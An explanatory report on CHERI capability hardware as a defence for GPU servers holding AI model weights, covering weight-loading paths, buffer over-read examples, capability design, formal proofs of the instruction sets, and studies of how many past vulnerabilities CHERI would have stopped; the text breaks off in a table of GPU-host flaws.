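# CHERI capability hardware as a long-term basis for secure machine learning hosts

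## GPU servers, memory-corruption attacks and CHERI capabilities

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor extension that the University of Cambridge and SRI International have developed since about 2010. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number that gives a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a "capability", a pointer that also carries the limits of the memory it may reach, and the processor checks those limits at every use. Many of the errors that let attackers take over C and C++ programs then crash the program instead.

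The servers that run large AI models depend on large amounts of C and C++ code. They also hold the models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which are worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the policy research organisation RAND, lists only two other things that a thief needs. One is the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The other is the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. How CHERI could help protect such a server depends first on where the weights are while the server loads and runs the model.

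### From storage to GPU memory

In a GPU server, the GPUs do the model's arithmetic, and each has its own memory. The rest of the server is the host, which includes the CPU, main memory, operating system and other software. The host finds the weight files, reserves space on the GPU and starts copying the weights there. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a loading program handles the model's tensors (the arrays that make up the weights) one at a time, reading each from disk into host memory and then copying it to GPU memory.

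Loaders commonly do the first half by memory mapping. The program calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, which makes a file appear as a range of memory addresses and fetches each part from disk when the program first touches it. *UMLoad* (2026), a study of machines whose CPU and GPU share one memory, reports that accessing the mapped range brings the file's contents into the page cache, an area of main memory that the kernel manages for all programs. The data is then copied from there to the GPU, either directly or through a staging buffer. The kernel keeps those pages in place until it needs the memory for something else, so a copy of the weights can outlast the process that loaded it. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that the default loader in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, also maps the weight files into CPU memory before the GPU transfer.

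Some systems keep weights in main memory for longer than a single load. *DeepServe* (2025) serves many models from one cluster. Its manager predicts which models will soon need more servers and loads their weights into the page cache ahead of time, so a host can hold a complete model before it has answered a request. Training also moves weights from the GPU to the host. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes how training software saves its progress by flushing tensors from the GPU into host buffers, then to files on slower storage while training continues.

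Other loaders bypass main memory entirely or nearly so. *Breaking the Ice* compared vLLM's default loader with two alternatives, and the fastest was CoreWeave's Tensorizer, which can place tensors on the GPU without first staging them in CPU memory. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage serves the same purpose. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide*, the storage device transfers data straight into GPU memory by direct memory access, so the CPU does not copy it. The host is still involved, because in NVIDIA's software stack the storage drivers call an NVIDIA kernel driver, and host software sets the source and destination of each transfer. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably send the data somewhere else.

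Several pieces of host software can therefore read the weights or help an attacker read them. The kernel can read the page cache and every process's memory. The GPU driver, part of which runs inside the kernel, maps GPU memory and programs the copies. The container runtime, which starts each application in its own restricted environment, runs with administrator rights, so a flaw in it can let code escape from a container to the host. The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on the server board that powers, updates and monitors the machine from outside the operating system. An attacker who controls it may be able to change what the server boots, and so everything that runs afterwards. The inference server maps the weights into its own memory and also parses requests that strangers send over a network.

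### Reading past the end of a buffer

Suppose that an inference server, written in C, copies each incoming request into a 4,096-byte buffer that occupies addresses 100,000 to 104,095. The program happens to keep a 32-byte secret key at address 104,096, immediately after the buffer. A client can ask the server to send its request back, and the client's message includes a field that is supposed to give the request's length. An attacker sends 500 bytes but puts 4,200 in the field. The handler copies 4,200 bytes into the reply without checking that number against the buffer's size, so the reply includes 104 bytes from beyond the buffer, and these contain the key.

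An ordinary processor does not prevent this. The pointer is a 64-bit number, and adding 4,096 to it gives another valid number. The processor checks memory accesses page by page and process by process, but the key and the buffer belong to the same process. The hardware has no record that the programmer meant to keep them separate.

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, worked this way, and *Introduction to CHERI*, a 2025 slide deck by Watson, Moore and colleagues, uses it to present the problem. RAND cites reports that attackers used Heartbleed for months before its disclosure, and notes that many systems remained vulnerable long after a patch existed. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a similar flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. An attacker uploads a model file that declares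 a tensor larger than the file itself. While converting the model to another numerical format, the server reads past the end of its buffer and includes the neighbouring memory in the converted model. The attacker then has the server upload that model to a registry the attacker controls. The leak can include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) put the number of affected servers at over 300,000. The source files that OSV names are in Go, a language whose compiler normally inserts bounds checks, so switching to a safer language does not by itself rule out such flaws.

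An over-read is a slow way to steal a model. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, and at 104 bytes a time one terabyte would take nearly ten billion requests, even if each returned a new slice. The key is more useful to an attacker because it may unlock the storage that holds the weight files. The same mistake is worse in a write. If the handler copies 4,200 bytes into the buffer, the last 104 overwrite whatever lies next to it. If that includes the address of a function that the program will later call, the attacker can choose what the program does next, and can then act from inside the process that has the weights mapped.

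Errors of this kind break spatial safety, because the program touches memory outside the object that the pointer refers to. A use-after-free breaks temporal safety. Suppose the handler finishes with its 4,096-byte buffer and frees it, but a logging routine still holds the old pointer. The memory allocator gives the same 4,096 bytes to the next request, in which an administrator sends a password. When the logging routine runs, it writes out the contents of addresses 100,000 to 104,095, as its author intended. Those addresses are all in range, but they now hold a different object, so the password goes into the first client's log.

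### The fields of a capability

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability occupies 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one bit that the processor stores separately. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes the capability's fields, each of which contributes to the protection.

The *address* is a full 64-bit address, the same number that an ordinary pointer would hold.

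The *bounds* are the lowest and highest addresses that the capability may reach. Uncompressed, two bounds, an address and the remaining fields would take 256 bits. CHERI compresses the bounds by storing them relative to the address, which works because a pointer nearly always lies inside its object or close to it, so the three numbers share most of their leading digits. Small objects still get exact bounds, but large ones must start and end on coarser boundaries, so an allocator has to pad them to fit. C programs also routinely move a pointer a little beyond its object and back again. According to *CHERI capabilities*, a page of CTSRD-CHERI's own documentation, such a pointer stays valid but still gives access only to memory inside the bounds.

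The *permissions* determine whether the program may use the capability to load data, store data, load and store other capabilities, or fetch instructions.

The *object type* is normally −1. Any other value means the capability is "sealed", so the program can hold it but cannot change it or read memory through it.

The *validity tag* is the single extra bit that marks a genuine capability, and the other fields would be of little use without it. The tag has no address of its own, so no ordinary store can set it. The hardware keeps one tag for every 128-bit unit of memory and clears it whenever a program writes plain data over any part of that unit. The prototypes keep the tags in a reserved area of less than 1% of main memory.

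Now the attacker sends the same request to the same server on a CHERI processor. The handler's source code is unchanged, but the compiler has made every pointer a capability (producing "pure-capability code"), and the memory allocator has returned a capability with a lower bound of 100,000 and an upper bound of 104,096. For each byte the handler copies, the processor checks that the capability's tag is set, that it is unsealed and permits loading, that the address plus the size of the access does not exceed the upper bound, that the address is not below the lower bound, and that the address is properly aligned. The processor translates the address and reads memory only after these checks pass. Watson and colleagues give the checks in their formal definition of the load instruction for the first, MIPS-based version of CHERI.

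The first 4,096 bytes pass the bounds check. At byte 4,097 the address is 104,096, and adding the one byte of the access gives 104,097, which exceeds the upper bound. The processor raises an exception, which the formal definition calls a length violation, and does not perform the load, so no part of the key reaches a register. Control passes to the kernel, which would normally stop the process. The server is then down until something restarts it, and an attacker who can resend the request can bring it down again. Replacing a leak with an outage is a good exchange when the data at risk is model weights, but operators still have to plan for the outages.

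If an attacker overwrites a stored pointer with a chosen address, the write clears the tag on that unit of memory, and the next load through the damaged pointer fails the tag check. An overflow can still succeed if it stays within its bounds, as it can when a program packs several fields into one object, but even then the attacker cannot create a working pointer by writing bytes.

These checks miss two kinds of error. The first is the use of a stale capability. The logging routine's capability in the use-after-free example still has its tag, permissions and correct bounds, so the processor allows the access. Preventing this requires revocation, in which software finds and invalidates leftover capabilities before the allocator reuses the memory. The second is an access that stays within bounds that are too wide. The kernel sets bounds for mapped files, the run-time linker for global variables,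 the compiler for stack variables and the allocator for heap memory. A program that obtains one large block and divides it up itself, as machine-learning frameworks commonly do with their memory pools, gets a single pair of bounds for the whole block. Unless someone adapts the pool code to narrow those bounds, an over-read from one piece of the pool to the next passes every check.

### Monotonicity, sealing and compartments

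Bounds would be useless if an attacker with a foothold could widen them, so CHERI prevents this with two rules. First, a program can make a valid capability only from another valid capability, using the instructions provided for this. Second, the new capability can never have wider bounds or more permissions than its parent, a property called monotonicity. If code tries to break the second rule, for instance by requesting bounds of 8,192 bytes from a capability to 4,096 bytes, some versions of CHERI raise an exception immediately. Others return a capability with its tag cleared, which then fails when the program tries to use it.

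All authority in the machine therefore comes from boot. When the processor starts, it clears every tag in memory and gives the firmware capabilities to the whole address space. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, and so on through the hypervisor and the operating system to the application, and each stage can narrow what it passes on. An application starts with capabilities to its own code, its stack, its arguments and little else. In pure-capability code, the register that would let plain integers work as addresses is empty, so an attacker cannot use a supplied number as an address. When the application later maps a file, the kernel returns a capability to that mapping only.

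The rule also protects the kernel from its callers' mistakes. CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* gives the example of a program that passes the kernel a pointer to a buffer for the kernel to fill. The kernel has the right to write anywhere in the program's memory, so on an ordinary processor a wrong length makes it write past the buffer. On CHERI, the kernel can write through the capability that the program passed, which stops the write at the buffer's end. Security researchers call the general problem a confused deputy, a privileged program that misuses its rights on behalf of a less privileged one.

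Monotonicity makes it possible to reason about completely untrusted code. Whatever the code does, it can reach only the memory covered by capabilities in its registers and by capabilities it can load, directly or indirectly, from that memory. The reachable memory cannot grow until control passes to another part of the program. A compartment is a part of a program whose reachable memory is closed off from the rest.

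A less trusted compartment must be able to call a more trusted one, and the call has to give the callee rights that the caller lacks. CHERI does this with sealing. The callee creates two sealed capabilities with matching object types, one to the code at its entry point and one to its private data, and gives them to the caller. The caller can store them and pass them around, but it cannot read through them or move the entry point. A jump instruction checks that the two types match, unseals both capabilities and goes to the entry point in a single step. A running program's rights can otherwise increase only through exceptions or a simpler kind of sealed entry pointer that unseals no data, and both lead to code fixed beforehand.

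An inference server might put the code that parses requests in one compartment, with capabilities to its own stack, the request buffer, and a sealed pair for calling the code that runs the model. Only the model-running code would hold the capability to the mapped weights. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in the parser that no bounds check catches, and gains complete control of it. The attacker will not find the weights through any register or address within reach, but can still call the model runner through the sealed pair, as the parser did, and look for a second flaw there. Operating systems already offer something similar by splitting a program into processes, as the Chromium browser does, but processes share memory only in whole pages, and switching between them adds more overhead as their number grows. Watson and colleagues aim to improve on this by at least a factor of ten.

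Recompiling software for CHERI does not divide it into compartments, so someone has to do that separately. Compartments also do not help if the flaw is in the one that legitimately holds the weights, or if correct code sends the weights to the wrong person because an administrator gave that person access. CHERI checks capabilities inside the CPU, but a GPU or network card that reads host memory by direct memory access presents no capability. On today's servers, the barrier against a misbehaving device is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory pages a device may access.

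### Lineage

Cambridge built an earlier capability computer, the CAP, in the 1970s, and Watson and colleagues credit conversations with David Wheeler and Paul Karger about it. CHERI began in 2010 with a contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its first version extended the 64-bit MIPS instruction set. The team then worked with Arm to design a version for Arm's 64-bit processors. This became Morello, a prototype processor and desktop-sized board that Arm produced under the British government's Digital Security by Design programme and distributed to companies and universities for evaluation. Current work centres on RISC-V, an open instruction set. It includes CHERIoT, a microcontroller design that began at Microsoft, and "Y", a CHERI extension for 32-bit and 64-bit processors that RISC-V International is standardising. The CHERI Research Centre, founded at Cambridge in 2025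 with government support, runs its website on a Morello board, with the web server divided into compartments. For x86-64, the instruction set of most servers, the 2019 report contained only a sketch of a CHERI extension.

### The attacker at SL5, and the rest of the defence

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force that wants SL5 to be within reach by 2028 or 2029, describes such an attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, who spend years on one operation with a budget of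 up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed about what would suffice, with views ranging from the belief that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone to the belief that no system would be much of an obstacle to such a state.

An attacker of this size is likely to know of software flaws that the defenders do not. The best argument for CHERI at SL5 is that it checks bounds on every memory access and so, unlike a patch, can stop an over-read even if nobody has reported the bug behind it.

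RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Memory corruption is relevant to only some of them, especially running unauthorised code, but also exploiting flaws in access-control software and in the machine-learning stack. CHERI does not protect against bribery, extortion, a planted employee or a break-in, and does little against a stolen password. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the connected device. Defending against one category does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker may be able to reach the weights through either, without necessarily going through a server. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AI companies' weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND's benchmark for SL5 therefore calls for eight independent layers of security, including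 a fully isolated network for stored weights. Thiergart and colleagues add shielded buildings, vetted staff, checks on suppliers and a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights.

The same draft also describes a plan for protecting the weights if the host is compromised. Weights would reach the GPU or other accelerator in encrypted form, and only the accelerator would decrypt them, so the page cache and staging buffers would hold nothing readable. A memory-corruption attack on the host would then no longer yield the weights directly, and CHERI on the host would do correspondingly less to protect them. Current products fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Thiergart and colleagues write, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a protected environment inside the CPU, whose software can have memory errors like any other.

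## What formal proofs guarantee

The example of the parser and the model runner works only if the processor enforces its rules for every program, including an attacker's. Arm's Morello has 409 instructions, and a single one that let code widen a capability would break the protection, because the attacker chooses which instructions to run. Testing covers only some programs, so the CHERI researchers specified whole instruction sets in a form that a computer can reason about. They then used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that the rules hold whatever code runs.

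In *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (2022), Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues proved security properties of the Morello architecture before Arm had finished the chip. They point out that every processor that follows a flawed instruction set inherits the flaw, and its makers probably cannot repair it after sale.

### Instruction sets written as programs

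The CHERI team defines its instruction sets in Sail, a small programming language for describing instructions, whereas most chip makers use manuals of several thousand pages that mix prose with pseudocode no machine can run. Sail's tools turn one definition into both an emulator that runs real software and definitions that Isabelle can read. The proof is therefore about the design that the engineers use rather than a simplified copy.

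The first proof used a model of CHERI-MIPS written in L3, an older language than Sail. Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues published it in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (2020), while they were moving to Sail. Their L3 emulator booted the FreeBSD operating system in about four minutes, so they could run the same programs on the emulator and the prototype hardware and look for differences. Tests they generated from the model exposed a security-relevant bug in the hardware.

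Arm wrote the Morello specification in its own language, ASL. Bauereiss and colleagues translated it automatically into Sail, and from Sail into Isabelle. RISC-V International has since adopted the team's Sail model of the basic RISC-V instruction set as its reference formal model, according to the researchers' account on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

### The theorem

The main theorem is about the capabilities that a piece of code could ever obtain without outside help. Let s be the state of the machine, meaning the contents of its registers and memory, and let R(s) be the set of capabilities that the running code can reach from there. Four rules define R(s):

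- Any capability in a register that the code may read is in R(s).
- If a capability in R(s) permits the code to load capabilities from some region of memory, the capabilities stored in that region are in R(s).
- If a capability is in R(s), so is every narrower version of it.
- If R(s) contains the authority to seal or unseal capabilities of some object type, it also contains the results of doing so.

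"Narrower" has an exact meaning here. Nienhuis and colleagues write c′ ≤ c if c′ has no valid tag, if c′ and c are identical, or if both are valid and unsealed and

bounds(c′) ⊆ bounds(c) and permissions(c′) ⊆ permissions(c).

They also require a few minor fields to agree. The comparison does not include the address, so a program can change where a pointer points without changing the pointer's authority.

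Suppose that the code now runs any sequence of instructions, which leaves the machine in state s′. The theorem, called reachable capability monotonicity, is

R(s′) ⊆ R(s).

Code can lose capabilities as it runs, but it cannot gain any. The request parser in the inference server can reach no capability to the weights, so an attacker who takes over the parser cannot obtain one by running more instructions there.

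The guarantee lasts until control crosses into another domain, through an exception or a call to a sealed capability that the code could not have unsealed itself. When the parser calls the model runner, the processor installs the runner's capabilities, which were not in R(s), and the theorem no longer applies. For CHERI-MIPS, Nienhuis and colleagues also proved that if the software has set up an isolated compartment correctly, the compartment changes no memory outside its own region before it gives up control, and control then passes either to an exception handler or to an entry point that the compartment had a right to call.

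### A capability load, step by step

The proof works by induction. If every instruction leaves R the same or smaller, so does any finite sequence of instructions. Bauereiss and colleagues reduced the claim about each instruction to four properties. Any valid capability that an instruction writes to a register must come from capabilities the instruction already had, except in the permitted kinds of domain crossing. Any valid capability that it writes to memory must also come from capabilities it already had, without that exception. Access to privileged registers needs a special permission, and every load or store needs a capability with suitable bounds and permissions.

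A Morello instruction can load a capability from a fixed distance away from the running code. The program counter capability, which also limits where the processor may fetch instructions, authorizes the load. Suppose this capability covers addresses 496,000 to 519,999 and points to 500,000, and the instruction contains the number 32. Capabilities occupy 16 bytes, so the processor adds 32 × 16 to 500,000 and gets the address 500,512. It applies the usual load checks to the program counter capability and, if they pass, reads the 16 bytes and their tag. If the program counter capability permits loading data but not capabilities, the processor clears the tag on the loaded copy. It then writes the result to a register.

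If the tag on the result is clear, the register now holds plain data, and R has not grown. If the tag is set, the program counter capability must have had permission to load capabilities from address 500,512. By the second rule in the definition, the loaded capability was already in R(s), and the instruction has only copied it. Without the step that clears the tag, code with permission to read data but not capabilities could have loaded a working capability, and R would have grown. Even this simple instruction depends on 7,300 lines of Sail, mostly because of address translation.

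The function that narrows a capability's bounds was the hardest to verify, because compression forces the bounds of large objects onto coarser boundaries. Rounding a bound outwards could in principle take it beyond the parent's. Suppose a program requests a region starting at 100,010, but a region of that size can start only at a multiple of 64. The processor rounds down to 99,968. The parent region contains the requested one, so its boundaries are at least as coarse and its start is also a multiple of 64. Since the parent starts no later than 100,010, it must start at 99,968 or earlier, so the rounded bound is still inside it. The CHERI-MIPS proof avoided this difficulty because it covered an earlier format that stored both bounds in full.

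### Size of the proofs, and the errors they exposed

| | CHERI-MIPS | Morello |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | about 180 | 409 |
| Specification | about 7,000 lines of L3 | 62,000 lines of ASL, or 210,000 in Isabelle |
| Capability format | 256 bits, uncompressed | 128 bits, compressed |
| Proof | 33,000 lines, 16,000 of them generated | about 54,500 lines, 37,000 of them generated |
| Effort | about three person-years | about four person-years, including preparation |
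| Time for Isabelle to check | 25 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes |

The researchers updated the Morello proof as the design changed. Arm sent them a new snapshot of the specification each week, and their tools regenerated most of the proof from it. The proof took four person-years, which is little compared with the effort of developing a processor, so the work would not stop a manufacturer from doing the same for a server chip.

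Ordinary review had missed three errors in Morello. The function that sets bounds could corrupt the top bits of a bound even for a legitimate request. A branch instruction could alter a sealed capability, which would then have reached the exception handler. An existing Arm instruction that fills a block of memory with zeros lacked a capability check, so any code could have erased memory it had no right to touch. That instruction has nothing to do with creating capabilities, so its error is a good argument for proving the property across the whole instruction set, not only the new part. Arm fixed all three errors before sending the chip for manufacture.

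Proof work on CHERI-MIPS found that one store instruction could write a byte past the end of its permitted region. Another instruction, used for calls between compartments, exposed the callee's unsealed code capability to the caller. The work also led the team to a flaw in CheriBSD, its version of FreeBSD, that let one compartment obtain another's private data capability by deliberately causing a crash at the right moment. The written statement of one security goal was also wrong, because it implied that a trusted compartment would lose access to its own memory when called.

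### From the instruction set to a server

Nienhuis and colleagues say they have not proved that CHERI "is secure", a phrase they think has no precise meaning on its own. Their theorem and the one for Morello cover the instruction set, but a GPU server's security also depends on the chip, the operating system, the compiler and the page tables.

A chip can fail to implement its specification. One of the CHERI-MIPS errors, which let some unaligned loads read memory without permission, was in the prototype's hardware design as well as the model. Checking a circuit against its specification is separate from proving properties of the specification, and harder. *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers* presents what Gao and Melham call the first extensive formal verification of a CHERI processor. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks a weaker property directly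 on the circuit design. It checks that the capabilities a task controls cannot, taken together, gain access rights, but does not follow each capability separately. In 2022, the researchers wrote on their blog that full hardware verification of a processor as large as Morello's was beyond the state of the art.

Anyone defending against a state also has to worry about malicious chips. Instruction sets deliberately leave some results unspecified to give designers freedom, and Nienhuis and colleagues warn that a compromised processor could use that freedom to leak information while still obeying the specification. Their theorem rules out leaking capabilities this way, but not other data. The specification also does not model time or power. Ruling out attacks that exploit speculative execution needs a separate proof with its own hardware model, such as the one in *SCHERI* (2026). The theorem does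 not cover physical faults either, which *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) examines.

For a GPU host, the most important assumption is about page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory. The bounds in a capability are virtual addresses, and Bauereiss and colleagues assume that the mapping stays fixed while the code runs. Part of the GPU driver runs in the kernel. An attacker who controls kernel code that can edit page tables could map the addresses of the parser's request buffer to the physical pages holding the weights. The parser could then read the weights with a valid capability, and every check would pass. The theorem does protect against code that can neither write the page tables nor reach the privileged registers that control them. Kernel code therefore has to be correct, or the operating system has to keep these rights away from most of it. The proof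 also assumes that no external debugger is attached and that some experimental Morello instructions, which can put a tag on any bits, are switched off.

The theorem takes the starting set R(s) as given. If the kernel mistakenly gives the parser a capability to the weights, R(s′) is still a subset of R(s), and the weights are in both. The same applies if an allocator returns bounds that are too wide, or if a capability to freed memory has not been revoked. *Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024) adds the case of uninitialised memory. A program with a valid capability to a new buffer may find the previous owner's data if it reads the buffer before writing to it. *A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification* (2022) models how C pointers behave on CHERI, so that tools can check C programs for their own errors. This is a separate layer of proof that would have to be applied to each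 program.

The Morello proof itself has some smaller gaps. It covers one processor core at a time, whereas a GPU host has many. The researchers expect this to make little difference as long as a capability and its tag always reach memory together. Nobody has verified the translation from ASL to Isabelle. The researchers instead ran more than 25,000 of Arm's compliance tests, left out those that needed features the specification does not fully model, and found that 98.1% of the results matched Arm's simulator. They attributed most of the mismatches to features the model lacks, and found none that affected monotonicity.

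Later work has extended the results past the domain crossing. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves that software components on Morello can stay encapsulated, which is closer to what the parser and the model runner need. *Cerisier* (2026), which deals with attestation (showing an outsider which code is running), still uses a simplified machine based loosely on CHERI-RISC-V. The most complete plan, set out in *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025), is to verify the processor, loader, updater and operating system of a CHERIoT microcontroller, whose operating system is far smaller than a server's.

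Neither theorem applies automatically to a future server processor. A chip with the RISC-V "Y" extension would need its own proof. That proof could reuse the general part of the work by Bauereiss and colleagues, because they stated their four properties for any CHERI instruction set.

### Deterministic and probabilistic protection

Supporters of CHERI reply that even an incomplete deterministic guarantee is different in kind from a probabilistic one. In a talk on Morello, Grisenthwaite (2022) of Arm quoted Microsoft's judgement that CHERI, combined with other measures, would have "deterministically mitigated" most of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had examined. Probabilistic defences such as memory tagging, which checks that a small label on a pointer matches one on memory, let some bad accesses through by chance.

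The difference matters most against an attacker who can keep trying, and an SL5 attacker can make more attempts than any other. If a defence misses one bad access in a hundred, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A server that restarts after each crash allows such attempts unless its operators notice. Repeated attempts don't help against a bounds check, because the three-hundredth over-read fails for the same reason as the first.

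The argument holds for accesses that break a capability's bounds or permissions, on a chip that implements the specification correctly. It does not cover design errors in the chip or a kernel that grants the wrong capability. An attacker who finds such an error can probably exploit it every time, on every server of the same design. Proof has made flaws in the instruction set itself much less likely, but confidence in the circuits of a server-class chip still depends mainly on testing.

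## How many known vulnerabilities CHERI would have stopped

The proofs show that a correct CHERI processor refuses certain memory accesses whatever program is running. How much that would protect a GPU server depends on how many real flaws rely on such accesses. Researchers estimate that number by going through lists of past vulnerabilities and judging whether CHERI would have stopped each one. Advocates of CHERI usually start with the simpler figure that about 70% of serious security bugs are memory-safety bugs.

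### The 70% figure

In 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that memory-safety errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft had fixed each year from 2006 to 2018. In 2020 the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, found about the same share among 912 bugs they had rated high or critical since 2015. About half of Chromium's memory-safety errors were use-after-frees.

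Both numbers are counts of bugs that somebody found in very large C and C++ programs and that the vendor thought worth fixing. They don't measure how often attackers used those bugs. They also exclude stolen passwords and badly configured servers, which aren't bugs in the vendor's code.

People tend to drop these limits when they repeat the figure. A slide deck from the seL4 project, which develops a formally verified operating-system kernel, applies the 70% to "software vulnerabilities" in C and C++ generally. The figure also doesn't show how many memory-safety bugs CHERI would stop.

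### Microsoft's 2019 reports

*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed CHERI's theoretical effect on all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. It concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them.

This result is a share of memory bugs only, so it has a different denominator from the 70% figure. If 70% of vulnerabilities are memory bugs and CHERI stops two thirds of those, it stops about 47% of the total.

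The share of vulnerabilities stopped also depends on revocation, which protects against use-after-free on the heap. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) estimates that spatial safety and existing mitigations would have stopped about 43% of the 2019 vulnerabilities, and that adding heap use-after-free protection would have raised this to almost 70%. If these percentages have the same base as the 2020 analysis, CHERI without revocation would have stopped about 30% of all vulnerabilities.

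In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, a conference talk on the same work, Joly and Amar (2021) list bugs that CHERI does not stop without additional software: use-after-free, double free (freeing the same memory twice), use of uninitialised memory, and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. An attacker may exploit a type confusion without ever leaving the bounds of a valid capability. Joly and Amar still think that all these bugs are significantly harder to exploit on CHERI, because the attacker can no longer make up a pointer.

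### A desktop's past flaws

*Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021) applied the method to published flaws in an open-source desktop, covering the X.org display system, the Qt toolkit, the KDE desktop and five libraries that process images, fonts and XML. Most of the flaws dated from August 2016 to July 2021, though the Qt review went back to 2011.

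| Software | Entries reviewed | Stopped by memory safety | Stopped by memory safety or compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.org | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Qt | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| KDE | 28 | 4 | 12 |
| Five libraries | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| All | 72 | 26 (36%) | 53 (74%) |

The totals are rough because each X.org entry is an advisory that may cover a dozen vulnerabilities, while each library entry is a single vulnerability.

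The results for X.org and KDE differ because nearly all of X.org's flaws were buffer overflows in old C code, while KDE's were mostly logic errors. KDE's email program, for example, uploaded a decrypted attachment to the mail server, which neither memory safety nor compartments would have prevented. KDE's archiving tool could write files outside the folder the user had chosen, but a compartment with access to only that folder would have stopped this.

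The libraries are the closest match to the request parser in an inference server, since they also process untrusted data. Memory safety stopped all eight of the library flaws that could have let an attacker run code. Watson and colleagues rated the other 14 as ways to crash a program, which does not give an attacker the model weights.

Watson and colleagues assumed that heap revocation was in place, and they counted a flaw as stopped if an attack that would have run code now caused a crash. They only sketched the compartments on a whiteboard, and they assumed that calls between them would be fast. Their count of nine out of eleven for Qt includes five flaws that their own table calls unmitigated, with possible or partial help from compartments. They relied mostly on vendors' descriptions and did not try to exploit any of the flaws. They also left out GPU rendering code, including a GPU driver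 in the kernel. All three authors have worked on CHERI, and Watson leads its development at Cambridge, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### The Linux kernel

*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, University of Utah, 2025) covers software closer to what runs on a GPU host. It classifies 439 kernel vulnerabilities, 338 in Linux and 101 in FreeBSD, and at least two people examined each one. The Linux set includes 100 drawn at random from 2025, and most of the rest come from an earlier study of device drivers.

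| Fault in Linux | Number | Does CHERI stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 96 | Only with revocation |
| Out-of-bounds access | 67 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | Yes |
| Resource never released | 24 | No |
| Processor never released | 23 | No |
| Departure from intended behaviour | 18 | No |
| Uninitialised memory | 15 | No |
| Double free | 14 | No |
| Kernel panic or exception | 11 | No |
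| Missing or wrong permission check | 10 | No |

CHERI stops 223 of the 338 vulnerabilities (66%) with revocation and 127 (38%) without it. For Linux and FreeBSD together, the shares are 61% and 35%. The lower figures apply today because CheriBSD has no revocation inside its kernel. Li and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether a practical scheme is possible there.

Some of these flaws matter much more than others to a thief who wants weights. Most invalid pointers in the kernel are null pointers, and using one normally crashes an ordinary machine too, so CHERI gains little by stopping it. Unreleased resources, unreleased processors and panics also tend to cause outages. Excluding these four groups leaves 220 Linux flaws, of which CHERI stops 163 (74%) with revocation and 67 (30%) without it. This division is crude, since some invalid pointers give access to sensitive data, but it shows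 that revocation matters even more against theft than in the full count.

Stopping even the flaws marked "Yes" depends on the kernel's own code setting narrow bounds. CheriBSD has a macro that gives drivers a capability covering all physical memory. CheriBSD's developers have replaced 107 of its 401 uses with a version limited to one page. A driver that holds the wide capability could reach the page cache, where a host may keep a copy of the weights.

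Li and colleagues also compared CHERI with Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors, on the 234 driver flaws from the earlier study. They judged that Rust would have prevented 198 (84%), compared with 166 for CHERI with revocation and 89 without. Rust does better partly because it also prevents many double frees and uninitialised reads. However, Rust requires rewriting the driver, whereas CHERI mostly requires recompiling it.

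### The rest of a GPU host

A GPU host also runs NVIDIA's driver, the toolkit that gives containers access to GPUs, and an inference server. Six well-documented flaws in this software are of several kinds.

| Flaw | Software and date | Fault | Would CHERI stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit, September 2024 | A gap between checking a file and using it exposes the host's files | No |
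| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM, April 2025 | An optional component loads Python objects from the network, which can run code | No |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit, July 2025 | A setting in a container image makes a privileged program load the attacker's library | No |
| CVE-2025-23319 | NVIDIA Triton inference server, August 2025 | Out-of-bounds write | Probably, if the bounds are narrow |
| CVE-2025-23280 | NVIDIA Linux driver, October 2025 | Use-after-free | Only with revocation |
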